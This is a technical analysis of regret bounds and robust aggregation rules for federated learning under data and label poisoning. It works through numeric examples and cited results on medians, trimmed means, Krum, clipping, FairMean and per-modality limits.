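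The calculation also depends on the limit σ, but the update rule of Wang and colleagues has no step that keeps parameters between −σ and σ. A server could enforce the limit by resetting any parameter that leaves the range to the nearest allowed value. This never increases the distance to a Θ_best inside the range, so the calculation still holds. Zhang and Cutkosky report that without any limit on the parameters, existing algorithms can have extremely high regret even with tiny amounts of corruption.

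### Regret on clean or corrupted data

The calculation above measures regret on clean data, but in Theorem 2 Wang and colleagues measure the losses of both the learner and the best fixed model on the noisy data. With this definition, the clients' gradients are the correct gradients of those losses, so there is no deviation and the linear penalty is unnecessary. Ordinary online gradient descent then has a regret bound that grows like √T, provided that the assumptions also hold for the noisy data.

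Suppose the model is a single number θ and the loss is half the squared difference between θ and a sensor reading. All true readings are 0, but an attacker adds 0.1 to each. The model settles at 0.1, which is the best choice for the corrupted readings, so its average regret on them tends to zero. Its average regret on the clean readings tends to 0.1² / 2 = 0.005 per round, because the best choice for those is 0.

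Theorem 2 cites Appendix D for its proof, but Wang and colleagues posted the paper without appendices, so we cannot tell from the published text whether the proof uses the loss on clean or noisy data. Two things suggest clean data. First, the calculation for clean data reproduces the published penalty exactly, including the factor of 2. Second, in Wang and colleagues' earlier paper, on missing data, the regret formula uses the complete data and the bound also has a linear penalty, of order T(1 − β), where β is a lower limit on the share of modalities available to any client in any round. The noisy data in the statement of Theorem 2 may therefore be a mistake in notation.

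Both conventions exist in the literature. *Accelerated Rates between Stochastic and Adversarial Online Convex Optimization* (2023) measures regret against the perturbed data and contrasts this with other models of corruption. For a defence against poisoning, regret on clean data is more useful, as the sensor example shows.

### The sum and the maximum

The sum form is never larger than the maximum form. The two are equal when all blocks deviate by the same amount, and the maximum form is almost M + 1 times as large when a single block accounts for nearly all the deviation. The table shows an example with deviations of 0.02 in the accelerometer encoder, 0.10 in the gyroscope encoder and 0.01 in the head, leaving out the common factor 2σD.

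| Change | Deviations | Sum form | Maximum form |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02, 0.10, 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Halve the largest | 0.02, 0.05, 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Halve the other two | 0.01, 0.10, 0.005 | 0.115 | 0.30 |
| Remove the largest | 0.02, 0, 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Lowering the largest deviation lowers both forms of the bound. Halving the other two lowers the sum from 0.13 to 0.115 but doesn't change the maximum. A defence that targeted the maximum would miss this small improvement, so the sum is the better target. The largest deviation matters mainly because it can be reduced the most. In either case, the defence lowers an upper bound on regret, and the regret itself may fall by less or not at all.

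Fixing one encoder may not be enough. In the four-parameter model from the section on poisoned updates, a flipped label shifts every gradient by 1.00, so the sum and the maximum form are both 3.00. The false gyroscope reading of −3 shifts the accelerometer encoder's gradient by 0.76, the gyroscope encoder's by 2.76 and the head's by up to 2.76, which gives a sum of 6.28 and a maximum form of 8.28. If a defence removed the gyroscope encoder's entire deviation, the sum would fall to 3.52, but the maximum form would stay at 8.28 because the head would still deviate by up to 2.76. A defence for one modality therefore also has to deal with that modality's effect on the head.

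Real blocks also differ in size. If block m has D_m parameters, the same calculation gives a penalty of 2σ Σ_m D_mρ_m, so the block with the largest deviation doesn't necessarily contribute the most to the bound. With σ = 1, a block of 1,000 parameters and a deviation of 0.10 contributes 200, while a block of 100,000 parameters and a deviation of 0.01 contributes 2,000.

### Corruption in some clients or rounds

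Theorem 2 treats every client as if it had the largest deviation in every round. If only a fraction δ of the clients have corrupted data, their deviations shrink when the server averages them with the zero deviations of the others. The average deviation in block m is then at most δρ_m, and the penalty per client and round becomes

2σDδ(ρ_0 + ρ_1 + … + ρ_M)

With one poisoned client among five, this is a fifth of the original penalty.

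The gap between the published bound and a calculation with a separate deviation for each round is wider for short attacks, because a single bad round sets ρ_max for the whole run. Suppose a run has 10,000 rounds, the data are corrupted in only one, and the penalty for that round is 60 per client. The published formula counts 60 for every round, or 600,000 in total, while the round-by-round calculation gives 60 in total. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell as noise affected a larger share of the rounds. The maximum deviation can be the same for one noisy round as for a thousand, so it cannot reflect this effect.

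Results for a single learner do use totals. Zhang and Cutkosky's algorithms achieve a regret of order

‖u‖G(√T + k)

where u is the fixed model used for comparison, G is a known limit on the length of the true gradients and k measures the total corruption over the run. As long as k is no larger than about √T, corruption does not change how fast this bound grows. If G is unknown, the bound contains a further term, (‖u‖² + G²)k. Their algorithms differ from federated averaging, so the result does not automatically apply to it. But it shows that a regret bound can depend on the total amount of corruption instead of the worst round.

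The penalty can be smaller still for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at least as steeply as some parabola. For these, *A Regret-Variance Trade-Off in Online Learning* (2022) adds up the squares of the corruptions in each round instead of the corruptions themselves, so small corruptions count for much less. The sensor example has a strongly convex loss. With σ = 1, the linear formula allows a penalty of 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 per round, but the actual average regret tends to 0.005. Halving the attacker's offset would halve the linear penalty and cut the actual regret to a quarter.

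### A penalty that depends on the server

Theorem 2 covers only plain averaging on the server. To study other aggregation rules, let u_t be the update direction that the server applies in round t. We measure the loss on the honest clients' data only. The earlier calculation still works with u_t in place of g + d. The error is now the difference between u_t and the average of the honest clients' gradients, and its length in block m is the aggregate deviation ε_m.

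An inner product is at most the product of the two lengths. Let R_m be the diameter of the set of allowed parameters in block m, meaning the largest distance between any two allowed settings. The penalty per round is then at most

ε_0R_0 + ε_1R_1 + … + ε_MR_M

This Euclidean form connects a server-side defence to regret. It is a standard argument for convex losses and one local step, and is not part of Wang and colleagues' theorem. The length of u_t must also have a limit, because the full bound still contains η‖u_t‖² / 2 for every round.

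In the earlier example with five clients and one coordinate, the poisoned client had a deviation of 5. The aggregate deviation was 1 for the plain average and 0 for the median. If the parameter lies between −1 and 1, its range has a diameter of 2. The Euclidean penalty is therefore 2 for the plain average and 0 for the median, whereas the maximum form gives 10 for both. Allowing for one corrupted client in five reduces that 10 to 2, matching the plain average's Euclidean penalty.

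Robust aggregation can also create a penalty when no data is poisoned. If five honest clients have gradients of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 3.0, their average is 1.4 and their median is 1.0. Using the median then gives an aggregate deviation of 0.4 and a penalty of 0.8, while using the plain average would give no penalty.

If all parameters lie between −σ and σ, the diameter of a block is 2σ√D. In the worst case for plain averaging, every coordinate deviates by ρ_m and the aggregate deviation is √D · ρ_m. The product of the diameter and the deviation is 2σDρ_m, the same as in the sum form. The Euclidean form is smaller when most coordinates barely deviate. For example, if 100 of 10,000 coordinates deviate by 0.001 and the rest do not, the aggregate deviation is 0.01. With σ = 1 the diameter is 200, so the penalty for the block is 2, compared with 20 in the sum form.

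Reducing the diameter also lowers the bound. If the server kept each block within a ball of radius 5, the diameter would be 10 instead of 200, and the largest possible effect of a given aggregate deviation would fall to a twentieth of its size. However, the comparison model Θ_best would have to lie within the same ball. If the ball excludes all good models, regret looks low because it compares the learner only with bad ones.

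### Missing readings

Theorem 3 adds missing data. It uses γ_m, the most by which any coordinate of a single sample's gradient differs from the client's average over all its samples, and N_min, the smallest number of usable samples that any client has for any modality in any round. Each client aims to collect N samples. The linear part of the bound is

2TDK(M + 1)σγ_max(N − N_min)/N + 4TDK(M + 1)σρ_max

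An attacker who covers a camera or disconnects a sensor could cause this kind of loss. Wang and colleagues suggest filling the gaps to bring N_min closer to N, since the data largely determine γ_max. As with ρ_max, the worst client and round determine N_min for the whole run.

The two coefficients in this formula appear to be swapped. If a share p of a client's samples is missing, the average gradient over the remaining samples differs from the full average by p times the difference between the remaining samples' average and the missing samples' average. Both of these averages lie within γ_m of the full average in every coordinate, so the deviation is at most 2pγ_m. Inserting this bound into the error term gives a coefficient of 4 for missing data and 2 for noise, the reverse of the published formula.

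The squared terms of Theorem 3 support this reading, since their coefficients are 6 for missing data and 3/2 for noise, as expected from deviations of 2pγ_max and ρ_max. If the coefficients were swapped, the published noise penalty is valid but twice as large as necessary, and the penalty for missing data is only half what the calculation gives. When no data are missing, Theorem 3 also gives twice the noise penalty of Theorem 2. These factors of two don't affect how the bound grows with T.

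### The size of the bound for a neural network

Take a model with two modalities, 10,000 parameters in each block, σ = 1 and a maximum deviation of only 0.001. The penalty is

2 × 10,000 × 3 × 1 × 0.001 = 60

per client and round. A model that gives each of the six activities in UCI-HAR the same probability has a cross-entropy loss of about 1.8. The theorem therefore allows an average regret more than 30 times as large as the loss from pure guessing. To bring the penalty down to 1.8, the maximum deviation would have to be at most 0.00003.

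The assumptions also limit regret even if the model learns nothing. By convexity, the difference in loss between any two allowed models is at most the length of the gradient times the distance between the models, which comes to 2(M + 1)Lσ√D. The regret penalty exceeds this limit whenever ρ_max is greater than L/√D. With L = 1 and 10,000 parameters per block, that threshold is 0.01. The deviations of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.01 in the earlier table would make the bound useless at this size, in both its sum and maximum forms. Those values illustrate how the penalty changes when a deviation falls, but they do not predict a model's loss.

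The terms that grow like √T can be just as large. In a run of 10,000 rounds with a learning rate of 0.01, five local steps and φ = L = 1, the drift term averages 9,000 per client and round, even on clean data. With a learning rate of 1/√T, bringing it down to 1.8 would take about 250 billion rounds. The published squared-deviation term is loose because it contains the square of (M + 1)D, whereas the squared length of d is at most (M + 1)Dρ_max². With one local step and ρ_max = 0.001, the published term averages 9 per client and round, while the calculation above gives only 0.0003.

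A more basic problem is that a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights. In the four-parameter model, setting all weights to 1 gives the correct activity a probability of 0.88, for a loss of 0.13. Setting all weights to −1 gives the same result, because each encoder weight multiplies a head weight and the two minus signs cancel. Halfway between these models, all weights are 0, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. A convex loss could be at most 0.13 there. The first inequality of the derivation can therefore fail when an encoder and the head train together, and no choice of ρ_m prevents this.

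The loss is convex if the encoders stay fixed and the head has a single layer. With 128 features from each of the two UCI-HAR encoders and six activities, such a head has 1,536 weights. A maximum deviation of 0.001 would then give a penalty of about 3.1, still more than the loss from guessing but much less than 60. The server could still treat the modalities separately, since half the weights multiply accelerometer features and the other half multiply gyroscope features. The derivation works for any division of the parameters into groups, so each half can have its own ρ_m.

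## Robust averaging of client updates

With a plain average, the aggregate deviation ε_m grows in proportion to the size of a poisoned client's update. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits how far a minority of clients can move the result. A smaller ε_m gives a smaller bound on regret under the Euclidean form of the penalty, at least for a convex loss and one local step. The rules below compare the updates with one another, so they depend on the honest updates being similar.

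### Five rules applied to ten numbers

Suppose ten clients each send a value for the same coordinate. The eight honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.0. The two poisoned clients send −5 each. The plain mean of all ten is −0.2, so the model moves in the wrong direction.

The coordinate-wise median sorts the clients' values for each coordinate and takes the middle one. With ten clients, it takes the midpoint of the fifth and sixth values, here 0.9 and 1.0, which is 0.95. The trimmed mean also sorts the values, but drops a fixed number at each end and averages the rest. If it drops two at each end, it removes both values of −5 along with 1.1 and 1.2, and the remaining six average 0.95. Both rules work on each coordinate separately, so the result can combine values from different clients.

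The geometric median treats each update as a single point and finds the location with the smallest total distance to all of them. The plain mean minimises the total squared distance, which gives distant points a stronger pull. With unsquared distances, every client pulls equally hard however far away it is. For a single coordinate, the geometric median is the ordinary median, 0.95. For more coordinates there is no general formula, so the server has to approximate it step by step.

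Krum returns one of the updates it received. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the nearest updates, leaving out as many of the furthest as there could be poisoned clients, and it picks the update with the smallest total. With ten clients, two of them poisoned, each total covers the eight nearest updates, including the update itself. The total is 0.12 for a value of 1.0, 0.20 for 0.9 and about 212 for −5, so Krum returns 1.0. This value happens to match the honest mean here, but Krum always discards the information in the other nine updates.

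Centred clipping starts from a guess, usually the result of the previous round. It computes how far each update is from the guess, shortens any difference longer than a set limit, and adds the average of these differences to the guess. With a guess of 1.0 and a limit of 0.5, the honest differences cancel out and the two poisoned differences shrink from −6 to −0.5 each. They contribute −0.1 to the average, so the result is 0.9. Repeating the step brings the result to 0.875, where the honest and poisoned differences cancel out. With a bad guess of 0, the first step reaches only 0.3, because it shortens the honest differences too.

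| Rule | Result | Distance from honest mean |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Median | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Geometric median | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 0 |
| Centred clipping, one step from 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If the parameter can range from −1 to 1, the Euclidean penalty for this coordinate falls from 2.4 with the plain mean to 0.1 with the median. The median would be the same if the poisoned clients sent −500.

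The trimmed mean and Krum need an estimate of the number of poisoned clients, and centred clipping needs a limit on length. The two medians need neither. Krum is also slower with many clients, because it compares every pair of updates.

### The guarantee and its limit

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, describe the strength of such rules with a single number, κ. Suppose that f of n clients may send anything and the others are honest. A rule has robustness coefficient κ if, for every possible set of updates,

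ε² ≤ κ · (average squared distance of the honest updates from their mean)

The left side is the squared aggregate deviation. The average on the right is the spread of the honest updates. The server cannot identify the honest clients, so the inequality must hold for every set of n − f clients. When κ is small, poisoned clients can shift the aggregate only slightly relative to the spread.

Allouah and colleagues prove a value of κ for four of the rules. The table writes r for f/(n − 2f).

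| Rule | κ | 2 bad clients in 10 | 1 bad client in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 6r(1 + r) | 2.67 | 0.06 |
| Median, geometric median | 4(1 + r)² | 7.11 | 4.08 |
| Krum | 6(1 + r) | 8.00 | 6.06 |
| Lower limit for any rule | r | 0.33 | 0.01 |

In the example, the honest values have a spread of 0.015, so the deviation is guaranteed to be at most 0.2 for the trimmed mean (ε² ≤ 0.04) and about 0.33 for the median. The actual deviation was 0.05 for both. The guaranteed limits are higher because they also have to cover less obvious attacks.

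κ has a lower limit because the same set of updates can arise with different clients poisoned. Suppose eight of ten clients send 0 and two send 1. If the two that send 1 are poisoned, the honest updates are all 0 and have no spread, so a rule with any finite κ must return 0. If instead those two are honest and two of the clients sending 0 are poisoned, the honest mean is 2/8 = 0.25 and the spread is 0.1875, but the rule still returns 0. Its squared error is 0.0625, a third of the spread, so κ must be at least 1/3. The same argument gives f/(n − 2f) for other numbers of clients. If half or more of the clients are poisoned, no finite κ is possible.

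The smallest deviation that any rule can guarantee therefore grows with the spread of the honest updates. The deviation in a particular round can still be lower, as Krum's was in the example. When all honest updates are identical, every rule with a finite κ recovers them exactly.

The floor persists during training. If clients compute gradients on all their data and the spread never exceeds G², Allouah and colleagues prove that the squared length of the honest clients' average gradient at the final model is at most 4κG² plus a term that shrinks like 1/T. The result needs a smooth loss but not a convex one, so it covers some neural networks. It bounds how far the gradient at the final model is from zero, but does not bound the losses during training that make up regret.

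Poisoned clients can also send updates within the honest range. If the two poisoned clients send 0.8 instead of −5, the median and the trimmed mean are still 0.95, but the plain mean is 0.96, which is closer to 1.0. Clients that poison their data with generated samples may do this, since Sun and colleagues found that the updates from such samples were scattered like honest ones.

The table also shows that the trimmed mean's κ approaches zero as the share of bad clients shrinks, while the proved values never fall below 4 for the two medians and 6 for Krum. Suppose 50 honest clients send −1, another 50 send 1, and a single poisoned client sends 1. The honest mean is 0, but the median is 1 because the poisoned client gives 1 a majority. Krum and the one-coordinate geometric median also return 1. The trimmed mean drops one value at each end and returns about 0.01, as does the plain mean. When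 honest clients form two groups, a rule that picks a value near the centre of the majority can be as far from the honest mean as the groups are.

### Reducing the spread before aggregation

Honest updates differ for two reasons. Clients hold different data, and each estimates its gradient from a small random batch. Momentum reduces the second kind of difference. Each client sends a running average,

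m_t = β · m_{t−1} + (1 − β) · g_t

where g_t is its latest gradient and β is often 0.9. If the batch noise is independent from round to round and the model changes slowly, this average has a nineteenth of the noise variance of a single gradient. The honest updates then lie closer together, which leaves less room for a poisoned update to hide.

Momentum does not remove lasting differences between clients or a poisoned client's lasting deviation. In the error bound of *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, momentum shrinks the batch-noise term but leaves the label-poisoning term unchanged. With streaming data, momentum also keeps part of a poisoned gradient in the running average after the bad samples have left. With β = 0.9, this part takes about seven rounds to halve.

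Mixing reduces both kinds of difference. In the nearest-neighbour mixing of Allouah and colleagues, the server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates nearest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust rule. In the ten-number example, the eight values nearest to each honest value are the honest ones, so each honest value becomes their average, 1.0. Each −5 becomes the average of both −5s and the six lowest honest values, about −0.54. The median and the trimmed mean of the mixed values are both exactly 1.0.

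If a rule has coefficient κ on its own, mixing first gives a coefficient of at most

8f(κ + 1) / (n − f)

Mixing lowers the median's proved value from about 4.2 to 0.84 when two of 100 clients are bad, but raises it from 7.1 to 16.2 when two of ten are bad, even though mixing helped in the example. The formula gives a lower value for the median only when fewer than about 9% of clients are bad.

An older method, bucketing, places updates in random groups and averages each group before applying the robust aggregation rule. This reduces the spread on average, but not in every round, and one poisoned update contaminates its whole group. With ten clients in pairs, two poisoned clients can contaminate two of the five groups, raising the contaminated share of the rule's inputs from 20% to 40%.

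Allouah and colleagues compared the methods on MNIST with 17 clients, four of them malicious, and mixtures of digits that differed greatly between clients. All clients used momentum. The table gives the highest test accuracy during training, in per cent, when the malicious clients flipped their labels. Without malicious clients, plain averaging reached 98.0%.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
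|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 12.8 | 56.2 | 93.1 |
| Geometric median | 93.9 | 96.2 | 94.2 |
| Median | 33.3 | 70.2 | 93.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 36.9 | 70.2 | 94.8 |

Three of the four rules did poorly without mixing and much better with it. The geometric median did well even without it. The trimmed mean gained 58 points, although its coefficient already had the best possible order without mixing. Allouah and colleagues suggest that an average-case analysis might explain this gain better than their worst-case one. The comparison does not include a plain mean under the same attack, so we cannot tell how much of the damage in the first column came from the flipped labels and how much from the rules themselves.

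### When the plain mean is more robust

The argument for robust rules assumes that a bad client can send anything. A client with flipped labels cannot, because it computes a correct gradient for real inputs. If a share δ of the clients is poisoned, the plain mean differs from the honest mean by exactly

δ · (average poisoned update − honest mean)

In the ten-number example, the aggregate deviation of the plain mean is 0.2 × (−5 − 1) = −1.2. If no poisoned update is further than A from the honest mean, this deviation is at most δA.

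*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* compares this limit with the one for robust rules. Let ξ be the largest distance between any honest client's gradient and the honest mean. A robust rule limits the deviation to a constant times ξ, and for δ up to a third, that constant cannot be below δ/(1 − 2δ). With two poisoned clients in ten, the best possible limit for a robust rule is ξ/3, while the plain mean's is A/5, which is smaller whenever A is less than about 1.67ξ. Because ξ depends on the honest client farthest from the mean rather than the average one, the constant for robust rules is not directly comparable with κ.

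The paper's convergence theorems assume that poisoned clients change only labels and otherwise follow the training procedure, that the loss is smooth, and that batch noise has limited variance. The loss need not be convex. Under these assumptions, the average squared gradient for the plain mean settles at a level of order δ²A², even without an honest majority. If A is at most of order ξ, no rule can guarantee a lower order without knowing which clients are poisoned. The proved level for centred clipping is of order δξ², which is larger by a factor of 1/δ. For the trimmed mean it is of order δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)², which grows without limit as δ approaches one half.

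The condition that A is comparable to ξ holds for softmax regression, a one-layer classifier, when each honest client holds a single class that no other honest client has and the clients' inputs are of similar size. Zheng, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *FairMean*, give a limit on A that also covers deeper networks:

A ≤ H + √2 · s · Γ

H is the largest distance between a poisoned client's gradient on its correct labels and the honest mean, s is the largest share of labels that any poisoned client flips, and Γ is an upper bound on how strongly the model's class scores respond to its parameters. The factor √2 appears because a flipped label changes two entries of the prediction error by 1 each. If a client flips few labels, A is close to H, so the client is hardly more unusual than it would be without poisoning.

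In an example with ten clients, each client holds a different digit and starts from a model that gives every digit a probability of 0.1. The model's head has one bias per digit, which raises or lowers that digit's score for every image. For the bias of the digit 3, the client that holds the 3s computes a gradient of −0.9, which raises the score, and every other client computes 0.1, which lowers it. One of the other clients is poisoned and relabels its images as a digit other than 3. The mean gradient is −0.011 over the nine honest clients and 0 over all ten, but the median and the trimmed mean (with one value dropped at each end) are both 0.1. They treat the only client with 3s as an outlier and lower the score for a digit that the model should learn.

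Eight of the ten biases follow this pattern. For the digit that the poisoned client uses as its false label, the trimmed mean is closer to the honest mean than the plain mean is. The aggregate deviation over all ten biases is 0.09 for the plain mean, 0.31 for the trimmed mean and 0.33 for the median.

In the paper's main experiments, one of ten clients was poisoned. The plain mean was clearly worse than the robust rules for softmax regression on MNIST with data divided at random. When each client held a single class, every rule lost accuracy, but the plain mean lost the least. Small neural networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 gave the same ranking for single-class clients, and the plain mean generally stayed ahead when two or three clients were poisoned.

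The paper also trained a two-layer network on MNIST under 36 combinations of heterogeneity and flipping. It divided the data among the clients with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard method in which a smaller parameter makes each client's mix of classes more uneven. The table shows accuracy in per cent for some of these tests. FABA repeatedly removes the update furthest from the mean. LFighter groups the clients' gradients and discards the group that looks poisoned.

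| Dirichlet parameter | Labels flipped by poisoned client | Plain mean | Centred clipping | Trimmed mean | FABA | LFighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (similar data) | none | 94.4 | 93.9 | 94.3 | 94.1 | 94.2 |
| 5 | all | 94.2 | 93.8 | 93.7 | 94.2 | 94.4 |
| 0.1 | none | 94.1 | 92.5 | 91.3 | 94.0 | 91.7 |
| 0.1 | all | 83.3 | 83.1 | 80.5 | 94.3 | 94.5 |
| 0.01 (very uneven) | none | 94.6 | 91.6 | 80.1 | 86.8 | 86.8 |
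| 0.01 | all | 85.1 | 82.8 | 72.6 | 77.3 | 81.6 |

On the most uneven data, using the trimmed mean lowered accuracy by 14.5 points even without an attack, whereas having one client flip all its labels lowered the plain mean's accuracy by only 9.5 points. The plain mean was more accurate than the trimmed mean in all 36 combinations and more accurate than centred clipping in 35, though often by less than a point.

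When the data were uneven but not extremely so and the client flipped all its labels, the plain mean did clearly worse than FABA and LFighter, which remove whole updates or groups of them. At a parameter of 0.1, the plain mean lost 11 points to the attack, while FABA and LFighter lost none. On very uneven data, FABA and LFighter failed too, presumably because they could no longer tell a poisoned client from an honest one with rare classes. The comparison did not include nearest-neighbour mixing, which helped most in the tests of Allouah and colleagues.

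These results concern label poisoning. False sensor readings can change an encoder's gradient in proportion to their size, so A may be far larger than ξ unless the client's software rejects impossible values. A model poisoner has no limit A. The choice of rule therefore depends on what the attacker can change and on how much the honest clients differ. A server can use past updates to estimate this difference only if it trusts that most of those updates were honest.

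### FairMean: weighting clients by their loss

The plain mean keeps the updates of unusual clients but gives them no extra weight, so the shared model may still perform poorly for those clients. Fairness methods give more weight to clients with a high loss. But flipped labels also raise a client's loss, so these methods can amplify poisoned updates.

FairMean limits the extra weight. Each client multiplies its gradient by

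1 + c · loss / (loss + τ)

and the server takes the plain mean of the results. With c = 1 and τ = 1, a client with a loss of 0 has weight 1, a loss of 1 gives 1.5 and a loss of 9 gives 1.9. No client can reach 2. Clients compute the weights themselves, so the method relies on poisoned clients running correct software.

Zheng and colleagues tested it with ten clients, two of them poisoned, on Fashion-MNIST divided with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. Poisoned clients replaced each label either with a random wrong one or according to a fixed pairing of classes. The table gives the average, lowest, and variance of accuracy among the honest clients, with accuracies in per cent.

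| Method | Random flips: average | Worst client | Variance | Paired flips: average | Worst client | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 77.08 | 58.23 | 141.43 | 75.65 | 55.82 | 153.12 |
| q-FFL | 81.69 | 65.97 | 73.66 | 82.56 | 66.34 | 48.41 |
| AdaFed | 74.55 | 55.20 | 129.47 | 73.10 | 54.95 | 139.15 |
| FedMGDA+ | 73.68 | 56.93 | 126.05 | 76.93 | 56.19 | 155.32 |
| H-nobs | 84.19 | 69.60 | 56.79 | 83.99 | 67.47 | 67.89 |
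| q-FFL with trimmed mean | 54.24 | 19.09 | 431.55 | 63.07 | 19.37 | 466.48 |
| FairMean | 81.87 | 70.55 | 42.12 | 82.57 | 71.29 | 31.95 |

q-FFL is a fairness method whose weights have no upper limit, and H-nobs adds a screen on the length of updates to it. AdaFed and FedMGDA+ look for a step that improves all clients' losses together. FairMean raised the accuracy of the worst-served client by 12 to 15 points over federated averaging, but H-nobs had a higher average accuracy under both attacks. Without an attack, FairMean's average was 87.55%, slightly below the 88.35% of q-FFL.

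Adding the trimmed mean to q-FFL lowered average accuracy by 27 points under random flips and 19 points under paired flips. It also left one honest client with about 19% accuracy. This agrees with the earlier finding that trimming can remove useful updates from unusual clients. On CIFAR-10 with more uneven data, FairMean again had the best worst-client accuracy, but its lead over AdaFed under paired flips was only 0.4 points.

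FairMean does not lower the aggregate deviation. Zheng and colleagues prove that its update differs from the gradient of the weighted loss by at most

δ · [(1 + c)A + 2cG]

where G here limits the length of an honest client's gradient. With c = 0 this is the plain mean's limit of δA, and it rises with c. The weights also change the goal of training, so the update can differ from the honest clients' plain average even when nobody is poisoned. Regret as defined earlier counts the average loss, so a method that helps the worst-served client does not necessarily reduce it.

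### Penalties that cap each client's pull

Another approach limits each client's influence through the training objective. As in the personalised federation of Farhadkhani and colleagues, every client keeps its own model, and training penalises the distance between that model and the shared one. A client affects the shared model only through the gradient of its penalty. The size of this gradient grows with the distance if the penalty uses squared distance, but stays fixed if the distance is unsquared.

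*Projected Penalty-Gradient Tracking for Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* (Dong, 2026) uses a Huber penalty, which is quadratic for distances up to a threshold μ and linear beyond it. A penalty weight λ caps the pull that any client can have. Earlier methods of this kind, RSA and FRPG, need a full-length message from every client in every round. Dong's version allows compressed messages, which the server adds to a running record of each client's pull. A malicious client could build up its record over many rounds even if each message were limited, so the server shortens the record itself to length λ whenever it grows longer. The cap therefore also applies to model poisoners.

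If the ten numbers from the start of the section are the clients' own models and these stay fixed, the shared model settles at 0.875 with μ = 0.5. At that value, the eight honest clients pull it up with a total strength of 2λ and the two poisoned clients pull it down with λ each, so the pulls balance. Repeated centred clipping with a limit of 0.5 reached the same value because both methods cap a client's pull in the same way. In actual training, the honest clients' models also move.

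The cap applies to honest clients too. If an honest client's unusual data would pull the model harder than λ allows, the shared model is biased away from the best model for all honest clients, even without an attack. A larger λ reduces this bias but gives poisoned clients more influence. One of Dong's tighter limits on the bias requires λ to exceed the gradient of every honest client at the solution, and this condition failed in all ten test configurations with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.3.

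The convergence proof does not require most clients to be honest, but it does require a smooth and strongly convex loss. It therefore applies to a regularised one-layer head on frozen encoders, the same restricted model for which the regret calculation holds, but not to whole neural networks. In tests on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Dong's algorithms were the most accurate of twelve methods against Min-Max, a strong model-poisoning attack. Without an attack, a competing method based on compressed momentum was more accurate.

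## Limiting each modality separately

Krum, the geometric median and centred clipping depend on how far a client's update is from other updates or from a guess at the average honest update. They measure this distance over the whole model. If honest clients differ much more in one encoder than in another, that encoder dominates the distance, and poisoning in the other may go unnoticed. A server can avoid this by clipping or aggregating each part of the model separately.

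### How one block hides another

Suppose two honest updates are typically 10 apart in the image encoder's block of parameters and 1 apart in the motion encoder's block. Squared distances add up over blocks, so the full updates are √(10² + 1²) = 10.05 apart. If a poisoned client has an ordinary image block but a motion block that is 3 away from the others, its total distance is √(10² + 3²) = 10.44. This is only 4% more than usual, although its motion block is three times as far away as an honest one.

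A block can also dominate the total distance because it has more parameters. *Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via Layerwise aggregation and cosine distance* (García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2025) describes a small image classifier with 1.6 million parameters in its first dense layer and about 600 in its first convolutional layer. If all parameters varied equally, the convolutional layer would account for 0.04% of the squared distance. Even a tenfold increase in that layer's distance would raise the total distance by less than 2%.

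Li, Park and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about language models in *FedLNS*. Ordinary variation across a huge number of parameters can hide a malicious deviation, so their server looks only at the normalisation layers, small groups of parameters that rescale the model's internal signals. It compares each of these layers with that layer's median across clients. In tests with 200 clients, 40% of which trained on false target words, three types of model predicted text better with this defence than with six others. The models took only text as input, and the tests did not include attackers who imitate honest changes in the normalisation layers.

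The robustness coefficient κ shows what a server gains by treating blocks separately. Let s_m be the spread of the honest updates in block m. A rule with coefficient κ that works on whole updates guarantees only a limit on the total,

ε_0² + … + ε_M² ≤ κ(s_0 + … + s_M)

so the whole deviation may fall in one block. The same rule applied to each block guarantees

ε_m² ≤ κ · s_m

for every m. If the spreads are 100 and 1 and κ is 1, the whole-update guarantee allows a deviation of 10.05 in the motion encoder, while the separate guarantee allows 1. The guarantee for the model as a whole is the same in both cases.

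The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean treat every parameter separately, so dividing the model into blocks does not change their results. The division affects only rules that measure a length or a distance.

### Clipping each block

Clipping shortens an update that exceeds a limit and leaves its direction unchanged. To clip block m, the server replaces the client's gradient G_k^m with

G_k^m · min(1, τ_m / ‖G_k^m‖)

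where τ_m is the limit for that block. Every clipped block has a length of at most τ_m, so poisoning can change a client's block by at most 2τ_m. If a fraction δ of the clients is corrupted, the average moves by at most 2δτ_m.

A single limit on the whole update is weaker than separate limits, because an attacker can use all of it on one block. Suppose honest updates have a length of 10 in the image block and 1 in the motion block, and the server limits the total length to 10.05. A model poisoner could send an empty image block and a motion block of length 10.05. One such client in ten could move the average motion block by 1.1, more than the length of an honest motion block. With separate limits of 10 and 1, the total could still reach 10.05, but the client could move the average motion block by at most 0.2.

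Separate limits also preserve more of the useful data from a client with one bad sensor. If false readings lengthen the motion block to 100, the whole update has a length of 100.5. A total limit of 10.05 shrinks every block to a tenth of its length, including the correct image block. Separate limits shorten only the motion block, although they do not undo the false readings' indirect effect on the image encoder.

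Clipping also affects honest clients. If an honest block is longer than τ_m, it loses the excess, and this biases the average even without an attack. Adding the bias to the effect of poisoning gives

ε_m ≤ 2δτ_m + (average excess length of the honest blocks)

As an example, two of ten clients are poisoned, and the eight honest clients' motion blocks have lengths of 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 3.0.

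| Limit τ | Largest effect of poisoning | Largest bias from clipping | Bound on ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
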